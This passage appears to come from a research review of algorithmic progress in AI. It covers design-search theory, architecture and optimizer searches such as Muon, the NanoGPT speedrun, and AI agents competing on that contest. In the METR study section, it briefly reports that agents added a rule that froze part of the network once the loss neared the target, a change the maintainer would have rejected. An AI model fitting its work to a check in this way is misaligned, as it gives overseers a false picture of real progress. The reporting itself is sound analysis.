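where c(t) is the total cost after t attempts and t₀ sets the length of a slow initial period. The parameter γ measures how rare low-cost versions of a single component are. It equals 1 when costs are uniformly distributed, and is higher when low costs are harder to find. Once t is much larger than t₀, cost falls as a power of the number of attempts, and halving it takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts as before.

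The exponent does not depend on the number of components, n. A technology with more components improves slowly for longer at first, but eventually follows a power law with the same exponent. The next table shows how much d matters when γ = 1.

| Components affected by each change (d) | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost reduction from 1,000 times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 1,000x |
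| 3 | 8 times as many | 10x |
| 5 | 32 times as many | 4x |
| 10 | 1,024 times as many | 2x |

If AI research worked like this, running a thousand times as many experiments could transform the field or only double its efficiency, and the size of the design space would not determine which.

When some components affect more of the design than others, the slowest-improving component becomes a bottleneck. The average trend still follows a power law in the long run, but an individual technology may stall for long periods between sudden large gains. In that case, a breakthrough would be weak evidence that progress had permanently accelerated.

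*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) tested the prediction on 27 areas of technology, whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. It estimated how much components interact by counting six keywords in patents, including "prevent", which often signals an unwanted side effect. Technologies with lower counts tended to improve faster, as the theory predicts. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the count was 0.56, which accounts for about a third of the variation between technologies. But a keyword count is a crude measure of interaction, and other differences between the technologies could explain part of the pattern.

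The model leaves out most of what makes researchers useful. Its innovator picks changes at random, remembers nothing and never alters which components depend on each other. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better by drawing on science and earlier designs. They also suggest that engineers could speed up progress by reducing the connections between components. However, the model allows cost to fall to zero, and in that respect it favors the view that large gains remain.

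### What can make a large space searchable

More dimensions can also help, because a design that developers cannot improve with today's options may become easy to improve once someone invents a new kind of component. Nichol and colleagues similarly point out that in biology, an unmeasured mutation may connect two genotypes that appear to have only less fit ones between them. Hwang and colleagues also found that two random mutations in Fisher's model are less likely to conflict when the model has more traits.

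Extra dimensions make it more likely that an improvement exists, but they don't make each test more likely to find one. Suppose each possible change to a design has an independent 1% chance of improving it. The chance that at least one change helps is about 10% with ten possible changes and over 99% with 500. Even with 500, a developer who cannot tell which changes are promising will need about 100 tests, on average, to find one that works.

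Gradients remove much of this difficulty where they are available, which is why training works in a space of billions of dimensions. A gradient gives the direction in which small changes to all the parameters would reduce the loss fastest. Under Fisher's model, halving the distance to an optimum by random steps would take about 240 billion trials for a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters. Training uses six operations per parameter per token, about two to compute the loss and four to compute the gradient, so the gradient takes only about twice as much computation as the loss, however many parameters there are.

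Developers can calculate how the loss responds to a small change in a parameter, but they can seldom assess design choices so easily. To learn what a different type of attention does, for example, they usually have to train a model with it. The ease of searching among parameters is therefore weak evidence that searching among designs will be easy too.

Theory can replace some of these tests. Lourie and colleagues cite μTransfer, which rewrites several hyperparameters so that their best values stay the same as a model grows. Developers can then tune a small model and apply the results to a large one. In McNerney and colleagues' terms, this removes a connection between components, because changing the model's size no longer requires a new learning rate. Scaling laws also let developers choose how to divide computation between parameters and data without trying every division.

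Some regions of the design space seem more regular than others. Lourie and colleagues cite Yasha Pushak and Holger Hoos's finding that loss often has a single minimum across the settings of automated machine-learning systems. They also cite Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's finding that the boundary between settings where training succeeds and settings where it fails can be as intricate as a fractal. Neither result covers the choice between fundamentally different designs.

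### A simulation of self-improving search

An AI system that improves its own design might also become better at searching. niplav's blog post *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (2020) simulates this possibility. Each point on a grid represents an algorithm and has a value for its intelligence. The values come from a method for generating artificial landscapes, so neighbouring points tend to have similar values. The simulated AI starts at a random point. At each step, its resources grow by 0.1% and it moves to the best adjacent point if that is an improvement. It then checks every point in a surrounding block and moves to the best one. The block it can check gets larger as the AI becomes more intelligent.

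niplav ran the model once in each of 14 spaces, which had between one and eight dimensions and at most 43 million points. In nine runs, intelligence jumped at least once after the first step, and one jump made the AI about 16 times more intelligent. Jumps seemed to be later and larger in bigger spaces and in spaces with more dimensions. But the eight-dimensional run had two fairly early jumps of medium size, which niplav took as evidence against the link with dimensions.

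The simulation's setup also favours spaces with many dimensions. In niplav's code, an AI with an intelligence of 100 checks about 20,000 points per step in one dimension, but about 1.7 million in eight if it is far enough from the edge of the space. The simulation doesn't count the extra checks as extra work, whereas testing a real design takes a training run. It therefore shows that jumps can occur when better designs widen the search, but it cannot show that extra dimensions make improvements easier to find.

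niplav listed other faults, including the small number of runs and the use of a simple grid to represent the space of algorithms. In a later comment, niplav no longer endorsed the post much and objected that it makes most algorithms passable, when in reality "most learning architectures/possible minds are absolute garbage".

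## What have systematic searches for better architectures and optimizers found?

Researchers who search systematically for better designs usually find some, but in language models the gains confirmed by careful testing are modest. The best-supported gain comes from an optimizer called Muon, which reduces the computation needed for training by a tenth to a half, depending on who measured it.

### Replacing a transformer's curves

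A transformer relies on a few non-linear functions to learn anything complicated. One, GeLU, transforms each number in the layers that process each token separately. Another, softmax, converts similarity scores in the attention layers into weights that set how much each token draws on the others. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Damien Teney and colleagues tested whether other functions would work better.

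They replaced both functions with adjustable curves made of short straight segments. They used most of the training data to fit the model's ordinary parameters and a held-out share, such as 20%, to adjust only the curves. Several models with different random starting points shared the same curves, so the curves could not adapt to the quirks of any one model. They then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch to compare them fairly with the standard design.

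The largest gains came on toy tasks. On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, the new designs learned two to three times as fast as standard transformers, even though the standard transformers used the highest learning rate at which they could still train.

These gains often failed to carry over to other tasks. After a fixed number of training steps, the design learned on a memorization task was 43 percentage points more accurate than the standard transformer at memorizing, but 10 points less accurate at finding an item in a list and 15 points less at copying a sequence. Teney and colleagues conclude that the designs are very task-specific. Their results are a little more encouraging, since four of the eight designs, including the one learned on four-digit addition, did at least as well as the standard transformer on all eight tasks.

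On ordinary text and computer code, the gains were smaller but more general. The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on the training text. A design learned on Wikipedia, read one character at a time, lowered perplexity on all seven text and code datasets, by 0.7% to 12%, while a design learned on nested arithmetic raised it on all seven.

They also trained larger models on filtered web text, starting from code for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train models quickly. The table shows results for the largest model, which had 162 million parameters. ReLU is a simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the polynomial is a formula that closely follows the learned curve.

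| Function | Validation loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 3.72 | 9.5 hours |
| ReLU | 3.72 | 7.8 hours |
| Learned curve | 3.68 | 22.7 hours |
| Polynomial version of the curve | 3.69 | 8.1 hours |

By the Chinchilla formula, which is only a rough guide for different text, reducing the loss from 3.72 to 3.68 is equivalent to using about 14% more computation. The learned curve took almost three times as long as ReLU, so the slowdown would outweigh the gain. Teney and colleagues say in their introduction that the language gains are not directly useful because the standard functions run faster. They later say that the polynomial makes the slowdown "a non-issue". The polynomial does remove most of the slowdown, but its gain is equivalent to only about 10% more computation, and training takes 4% longer.

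The paper's main claim about language is that the standard transformer is not even a local optimum. Proving this takes only one small change that improves the design by any amount, so the claim could be true whether the possible gains are large or small. The researchers optimized the whole curve and reduced the loss by a few hundredths, which suggests that changing the curve further would help little while the rest of the design stays the same. A different form of attention might achieve more, but their method cannot represent one.

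The starting point also mattered. Curves that began as copies of GeLU stayed close to it and usually ended worse than curves that began flat. A search that started only from GeLU would therefore have missed part of the gain. Curves that began as copies of softmax barely changed, so softmax may be close to a local optimum.

### Earlier searches and what became of them

Automated architecture search became popular after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They used one neural network to propose designs for others and trained 12,800 image classifiers. The best had an error rate of 3.65% on a standard benchmark, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of a similar hand-designed network.

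Later comparisons suggested that clever search methods had contributed little. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) found that random search did at least as well as a leading method on one image benchmark and one text benchmark. *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2020) compared eight methods with randomly chosen designs from the same search spaces and found that many of the methods struggled to beat the average design. Researchers had built these spaces from parts that already worked, so most designs were good and few were much better than the rest. Architecture search did help produce some widely used image networks, such as EfficientNet, but developers of language models kept the transformer.

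In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) started with empty programs and evolved complete learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations instead of ready-made parts. The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, along with several known refinements. These programs solved only small image tasks and did not replace anything in use, but researchers later evolved programs for narrower purposes.

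One such search produced a modified transformer called Primer. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) reported that, at 500 million parameters, the model took a quarter as much compute to train as T5, an older transformer design. One of its two main changes was to square the output of ReLU. NVIDIA has used squared ReLU in its Nemotron models, but few developers adopted the whole design. In a test by Teney and colleagues, a small model trained on children's stories predicted 63.6% of tokens correctly with squared ReLU, 63.5% with ordinary ReLU and 63.7% with GeLU. That test covered one component at a tiny scale, so it does not refute the fourfold saving, but it gives no evidence that squared ReLU accounted for much of it.

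Another search produced the optimizer Lion, which Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They reported that Lion cut training computation by up to a factor of five on an image dataset, but on language they claimed only that it performed similarly to or better than Adam, the usual optimizer. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested it against AdamW, the standard version of Adam for language models, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Lion was at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly better, but it fell further behind as models grew. It still needs less memory than AdamW.

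Hand-designed changes had a similar record. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested dozens of published modifications in a single codebase. Most did not meaningfully improve performance, and most of those that did were either minor changes or had come from the same codebase. The modifications that helped included gated activation functions and a simpler way to normalize the numbers inside the network, both now common in language models.

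### Muon and the shrinking speed-ups

AdamW keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. It uses the second average to scale its steps, so that parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. It handles every parameter separately, although most parameters belong to matrices whose entries work together.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average of the gradients, which forms a matrix M. Any matrix is a sum of independent directions, each with its own strength, so we can write M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths. If one direction has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first as in the second. Muon uses UVᵀ instead, which sets every strength to 1, so it moves equally far in both.

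Computing the strengths exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. The simplest version replaces every strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Repeating this turns a strength of 0.5 into 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 1.00. Muon typically uses five rounds of a slightly more complicated formula.

Papers had claimed that Muon and several other new optimizers trained language models about twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that much of this advantage came from weak baselines. Several of the papers had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Tuning just the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

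They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that reduced the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. This took too much compute for models above about 500 million parameters, so they extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion. For each result, they estimated how many times as many training tokens AdamW would need to match it. At a fixed model size, this ratio is the compute-equivalent gain, apart from the optimizer's own calculations, which add less than 10% if implemented efficiently.

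No alternative to AdamW gave more than about a 1.4x speedup. The speedup from Muon and other matrix-based optimizers shrank as models grew, from up to 1.4x at 130 million parameters to about 1.3x at 300 to 520 million and only 1.1x at 1.2 billion. In the longest runs at 1.2 billion, Muon averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, slightly below AdamW's 67.15%. A scaling law fitted to these results predicted that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters if both trained on the usual amount of data.

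Later work is more favourable to Muon. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the gain shrinks when developers choose the wrong settings for larger models. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, to the size of the model, Muon kept a gain of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled these settings incorrectly, the gain quickly disappeared. They also show that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation, which explains why such estimates vary so much.

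In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues tested optimizers at NVIDIA on much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, of which about 8 billion were active for each token. Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW. Both also remained stable when each update used up to 100 million tokens, whereas AdamW's performance fell. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), developers trained Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 with Muon. This is good evidence that people found a better optimizer and that it works in very large models.

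The size of Muon's gain over AdamW remains uncertain. The developers of Kimi reported that Muon needed 52% as much computation as AdamW, a gain of almost 2x. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports 1.55x for Muon and 2.01x for a modified version. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports 1.4x to 1.7x across most training lengths. In Wen and colleagues' test setting, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again finds about 1.1x for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 1.2x to 1.3x for a variant that fixes the size of each weight matrix. That variant also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for both by hand.

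*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that Muon's benefit for the largest models depends on whether it changes the constant or the exponent in the scaling law. A better constant saves the same share of computation at every scale, whereas the gain from a better exponent grows with scale. If the exponent were 10% larger, for example, every ten-thousand-fold increase in computation would multiply the gain by about 2.5. The *Decoupling* paper found nearly identical exponents for Muon and AdamW, which suggests that Muon saves a fixed share of computation.

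Muon's advantage also depends on whether developers want to save data or training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when the researchers measured training time. Muon's calculations took more than half of its training time. The test used small models and basic software on one chip, so large developers would probably lose much less time. Another small experiment, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), trained models with 60 million parameters and then fine-tuned them on mathematics questions. With enough initial training data, the AdamW models forgot less as they learned the new material, even though the Muon models had started with a lower loss.

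### Searches run by AI systems

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to propose and test designs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which language models rewrite a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more. The system made one of the matrix-multiplication routines used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced their training time by 1%. This gain was achieved in training a frontier model, though the figure is Google's own. Like FlashAttention, the faster routine does not count as an algorithmic gain on a strict FLOP measure.

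*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searched for new linear-attention architectures. Standard attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation for long texts, whereas linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens. Language models proposed designs, wrote the code and analysed the results. The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs passed its tests for beating DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention model. The researchers tested about 150 designs at 340 million parameters, described 105 as state of the art, and trained the best five at 1.3 billion.

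The best design averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed rival. Its 0.97-point gain over DeltaNet is nearly three times Mamba2's. On average, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on benchmarks used during the search and by 0.29 points on new ones. This drop of more than half suggests that some of the apparent gain came from choosing designs that happened to suit the search benchmarks, though Xu and colleagues see the results as proof that the gains did not come from overfitting to those benchmarks.

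The comparison also does not show that ASI-Arch improved on the standard transformer, because the baselines all used forms of attention that need less compute. Xu and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the search twice and obtained similar scores. This is evidence that the search process is reliable, but it does not independently test the 105 designs. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms. It reports a similar architectural gain, also nearly three times Mamba2's.

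A more recent search started from a stronger architecture, the human-designed Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2). In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) assembled 16 research agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent received a briefing on a different scientific field and kept its own notes. In 80 rounds, the agents produced 63 designs that the system trained and tested with 150 million parameters. These were compared with GDN2 and other architectures, none of them discovered by ASI-Arch.

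The winning design adds a second, simpler memory to GDN2. The next table compares the two designs after training with equal computation. Lower perplexity and higher accuracy are better.

| Measure | 150 million parameters: GDN2 → new design | 1.3 billion parameters: GDN2 → new design |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 34.93 → 33.84 | 16.05 → 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from context | 54.74 → 52.33 | 11.22 → 11.04 |
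| Common-sense reasoning | 43.60% → 43.29% | 52.65% → 54.53% |
| Finding facts hidden in long texts | 25.79% → 29.76% | 66.86% → 67.29% |

The new design was better on every measure at the larger size, but its advantage in perplexity shrank, and its advantage in finding hidden facts fell from about 4 percentage points to 0.4. By Qiu and colleagues' rule of thumb, the improvement on Wikipedia text at the larger size is equivalent to using roughly 14% more computation. The gain in finding facts had been much bigger on a simplified test that guided the search, where the score rose from 28.91% to 50.00%.

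How the agents worked mattered more than how many designs they tested. The best design scored about half as high on the search's combined measure when the agents worked without the briefings on different fields, and also when they kept no private notes, even though both of these teams tested slightly more designs than the full team. Liu and colleagues appear to have run each version of the team only once, so luck may explain part of the difference, but the result fits the idea that research taste matters.

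The computation needed to test designs rises steeply with scale. Training one of Liu and colleagues' models with 1.3 billion parameters took nearly as much computation as all 63 search runs together, and training Chinchilla took about 750 times as much as that model. Automated researchers could propose thousands of designs a day, but they would still have to judge most of them by results from small models. *OPTScientist* (2026), a multi-agent search for optimizers, tries to allow for this by also considering memory use and behaviour across scales when it selects candidates. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), which compares research agents on nine measures of efficiency, found that discoveries made for one goal can serve as starting points for another.

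### Are all working designs close relatives?

One explanation for these modest gains is that working architectures are much alike. They are all deep stacks of simple layers that let signals and gradients pass through without exploding or vanishing. Once a design meets that requirement, its other features matter less as training scales up. Teney and colleagues cite two studies in which the choice of architecture mattered less at larger scale.

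James Betker, a researcher who joined OpenAI after several years of experimenting with architectures, takes a similar view in *Learned Structures*. He thinks only a few types of change matter across model sizes. Some make training more numerically stable, and others give the parts of a network new ways to interact. Attention does the latter by letting tokens affect one another, and mixture-of-experts models do it by choosing which parameters to use for each token. He regards Mamba as a reinvention of an existing structure. Betker admits he has no empirical proof of his theory, and he suspects that other useful structures remain to be found.

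If he is right, the effective dimension of the design space is low. But the similarity of today's designs doesn't rule out better ones elsewhere, because most searches stayed close to known designs. Teney and colleagues changed only two functions. ASI-Arch could write any code, but it started from DeltaNet and notes on about 100 papers. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origins of ASI-Arch's ideas, and it traced about half to that literature. AutoML-Zero searched much more widely and still arrived at neural networks trained by gradient descent. That supports the close-relatives view a little, though its tasks were so small that they may not have rewarded anything else.

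Hardware also keeps searches close to existing designs. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2021), Sara Hooker argues that some research ideas win because they suit the available chips and software, rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks caught on only after graphics chips could train them quickly. Today's searches also reject designs that run slowly on current chips. Liu and colleagues rejected any design whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as GDN2's, and ASI-Arch stopped runs that were more than twice as slow as its baseline. These rules make sense for anyone who wants a usable model, but they also remove designs that might do well on different chips.

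Muon's history shows how software can hold back a good idea. Muon is closely related to Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer from 2018. Khona and colleagues explain that developers preferred methods like AdamW partly because those methods are easy to divide among many chips, whereas matrix-based optimizers need whole matrices. NVIDIA had to write new software to run matrix-based optimizers efficiently at scale. Automated researchers might make other neglected designs practical by writing the software they need, but designs that need different chips would not help a software intelligence explosion.

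## How quickly do the gains shrink when one model is optimized repeatedly?

In the best-documented case, the NanoGPT speedrun, the average improvement shrank from 22% to about 1.4% within eight months and has held roughly steady since. The speedrun is a public contest to train one small language model as fast as possible. Contestants publish the code for every record, so outsiders can see how large each improvement was, where the idea came from and, very roughly, how much work it took.

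### The contest and its records

The contest started from a copy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a version with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. Contestants have to reach the same loss on the same chips in less time.

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lets contestants change almost anything, but not the training or validation text. Because identical runs give slightly different results, contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target. They also cannot use certain compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but add a long untimed preparation.

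Thirty-six contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, according to an April 2026 analysis by METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities. That is a 31-fold speed-up, or about 4.6% per record.

Some of the largest gains took little originality. For record 12, a contributor cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention efficiently. Record 18 saved about ten seconds by changing one number, the cap on the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, from 30 to 15.

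Later records were often more inventive but gained less. Record 62 added a table of learned vectors for pairs of neighbouring tokens, so the model could look up information about a pair directly. Record 58 introduced a form of attention that links pairs of heads, the units that compute attention in parallel. It made training 3.1% faster and came from about three days of testing some 30 ideas, most of which failed.

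METR used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to help rate the depth of each record. Shallow changes, such as adjusting a setting, and moderate ones, which took some expertise, together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas contributed only a further factor of about 1.5.

METR also traced where the ideas came from. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7x speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and inventions 1.6x. The optimizer Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26x speedup, so all the other inventions together contributed only about 1.3x.

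Most of the 31x therefore came from catching up with published research. Leading AI developers presumably use most of that research already, so the later records are a better guide to what further work on their models might achieve.

### Are the returns falling?

The next table divides the history at record 12 and at record 19, by which point contestants had imported most of the obvious techniques.

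| Records | Period | Training time | Total speed-up | Average gain per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | May to November 2024 | 45 → 5.03 minutes | 8.9x | 22% |
| 12 to 19 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 5.03 → 3.14 minutes | 1.6x | 7% |
| 19 to 77 | January 2025 to March 2026 | 3.14 → 1.43 minutes | 2.2x | 1.4% |

The decline was uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months. An observer in June 2025 could easily have concluded that there were no improvements left to find.

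The number of records is also a poor measure of effort, because contestants can submit each small change separately or combine several. Lines of code are no better a measure, as one contributor spent about 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting the small patch that became record 46.

In July 2026, METR tried to estimate how many hours the 82 records set so far had taken. It interviewed two people who had set 25 of them. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records with a combined gain of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR then had a language model estimate the hours spent on each record from its code and discussion, and raised those estimates by 58% to match the interviews.

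On these figures, all the records up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours of labour, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour. Each 1% improvement cost around $200 of labour before record 19 and around $2,500 afterwards, which is METR's rounding for about 16 hours of work.

Much of that twelvefold increase reflects the switch from borrowing ideas to inventing them. METR used a language model to estimate that a borrowed change took about two hours per 1% gain and an invented one about eight times as long. The $200 figure leaves out what the original researchers spent on the borrowed ideas, so it greatly understates the full cost of the early gains.

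More surprisingly, the price of a further 1% hardly changed after record 19, even though training time more than halved. METR relates this to a standard model of research from economics:

growth rate of efficiency = R × A^(−β)

Here R is research effort, A is the efficiency already achieved, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β were 1, doubling efficiency would double the effort needed for the next 1%. METR estimates that β was close to 0 in this period. If each 1% continued to cost $2,500, the next doubling of speed would cost about $175,000.

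METR found evidence that the work needed for a 1% gain stayed constant, which favours people who expect progress to continue. In McNerney and colleagues' model of design improvement, each halving of cost takes several times as many attempts as the one before, so the work needed should have risen. But METR's evidence is weak. A language model estimated the hours of work from the code, and its estimates matched the contributors' poorly across the six records compared. For record 46, it estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor's figure was 40. METR also doubts that the work needed would stay constant over a wider range.

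The estimate also omits about 500 hours that one of the two contributors reported spending on general thinking and discussion across 18 records. That is another 28 hours per record, which would roughly double the hours the pair reported for a typical record. If such background work has grown over time, returns may have fallen without showing up in METR's figures.

The record has continued to fall. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that Recursive's automated research system cut it from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, and a June 2026 post listed by Backlist (2026) gives the new time as 77.34 seconds. BestHub describes the cut as closing 18% of the gap to the hardware limit, which would put the limit at about 67 seconds. Such a limit normally assumes a fixed set of calculations, so a design that needs fewer could beat it.

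Most of the speed-up seems to have come from doing fewer calculations, so it would count as an algorithmic gain even on a strict FLOP measure. According to Jordan, by early 2025 contestants had cut the training text needed from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of nearly 14. Training time had fallen by a factor of 15, so the chips were processing only about 10% more tokens per second. Several records came from faster code, but other changes presumably made each token slower to process.

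METR cites analyses by Parker Whitfill and by Hans Gundlach of the longer period since GPT-2's release. Both found that the operations needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Their totals are very different because Whitfill estimated the speed-up on fixed hardware, including gains from faster code, at about 700x, while Gundlach estimated the reduction in cost at about 75x.

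### AI agents on the same task

Four of the first 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but a random sample of recent human records would get similar ratings. One of the systems, Station, found that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug people had missed for months.

For its July 2026 study, METR gave agents based on six models up to $10,000 each and asked them to improve on record 78. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips for up to five days. When METR retested the results, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement. The newer GPT-5.5 had gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

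METR summarizes such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a human achieves more improvement than an agent for the same money. The horizon was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, but it depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if a 1% gain from human work cost $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000.

Some of the agents' changes were useful. For example, GPT-5.5 noticed from its training logs that data loading was slow and rewrote that code. But the contest's maintainer would have rejected others, such as a rule that stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought much of it would be of little use for other models.

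Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools, describes a larger attempt in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). It used a separate track of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Contestants on this track can change only the optimizer, its schedules, the parameters' starting values and related settings. Two agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 H200 chip-hours. They reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human record of 2,990.

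People had improved the record by more than that while the agents were working. The project's code repository, Prime Intellect's *experiments autonomous speedrunning*, lists the best public record at the start as 3,225 steps. The agents could read the public submissions, and their best recipe relied on a variant of Muon that another contestant had published. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

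The agents also handled interactions between components badly. They kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When the researchers had Claude prune its final recipe, removing harmful parts and retuning some settings saved about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record. Early in the project, the agents dropped the optimizer SOAP without properly retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, but both of the best final recipes used SOAP for part of the network.

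Newer models went further in a later study of the same track. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models, none of which had internet access. Each agent had eight H200 chips and started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The table shows the best run for some of the models, and its last column covers the period after the first 24 hours.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Steps saved on first day | Steps saved per day afterwards |
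|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 165 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 130 | 23 |

The claimed human record was 2,600 steps, so Fable 5 recovered 82% of the human improvement in under nine days. This does not show that the agent could have made those improvements before people did. Prime Intellect judged that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that the techniques that worked resembled published ones, which may have been in the models' training data. METR had found a similar problem when it started agents from record 12 and some of them recalled later records by name.

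The best agents differed from the others in how they ran experiments, since nearly all the models found the same winning ideas. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one poor run, or treated a bug in their own code as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helped together.

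Every agent in the table saved far fewer steps per day after the first day. METR saw a similar pattern, in which each doubling of an agent's spending produced roughly the same gain. METR compares the search to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches soon picks them clean, and running it again doesn't help, but a more capable agent can reach higher. If this comparison is right, many identical automated researchers would soon run short of improvements, and further progress would depend on making them more capable.

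### What happens when the rules change

Even a small rule change can make a heavily optimized task easier to improve. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes by replacing the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The new tokenizer nearly halved the vocabulary, which greatly reduced the work needed to score possible next tokens. Jordan did not count this as a record because the tokens have to stay fixed.

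A new task can offer much larger gains. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) sets up a similar contest for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Training stops when the model matches a random forest, an older statistical method, on 38 prediction tasks. Eight improvements cut the training time on one chip from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speedup. On average, each improvement made training 73% faster.

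Many of these gains again came from borrowing. Muon cut training time by 27% with settings taken largely from the language contest. A faster attention calculation, a higher learning rate and some smaller changes then made training 5.4 times faster. Öztürk and colleagues found the last improvement, a 2.3x speedup, with help from autoresearch, Karpathy's program in which a language model repeatedly modifies and tests training code. People intervened during that search.

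The gains also lasted beyond the contest's easy target. After about 71 minutes of training, the improved model scored about 0.82, while the original scored 0.807 after a similar time. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the comparison used the same 38 tasks that had guided the contest, so part of the advantage may not carry over to other data.

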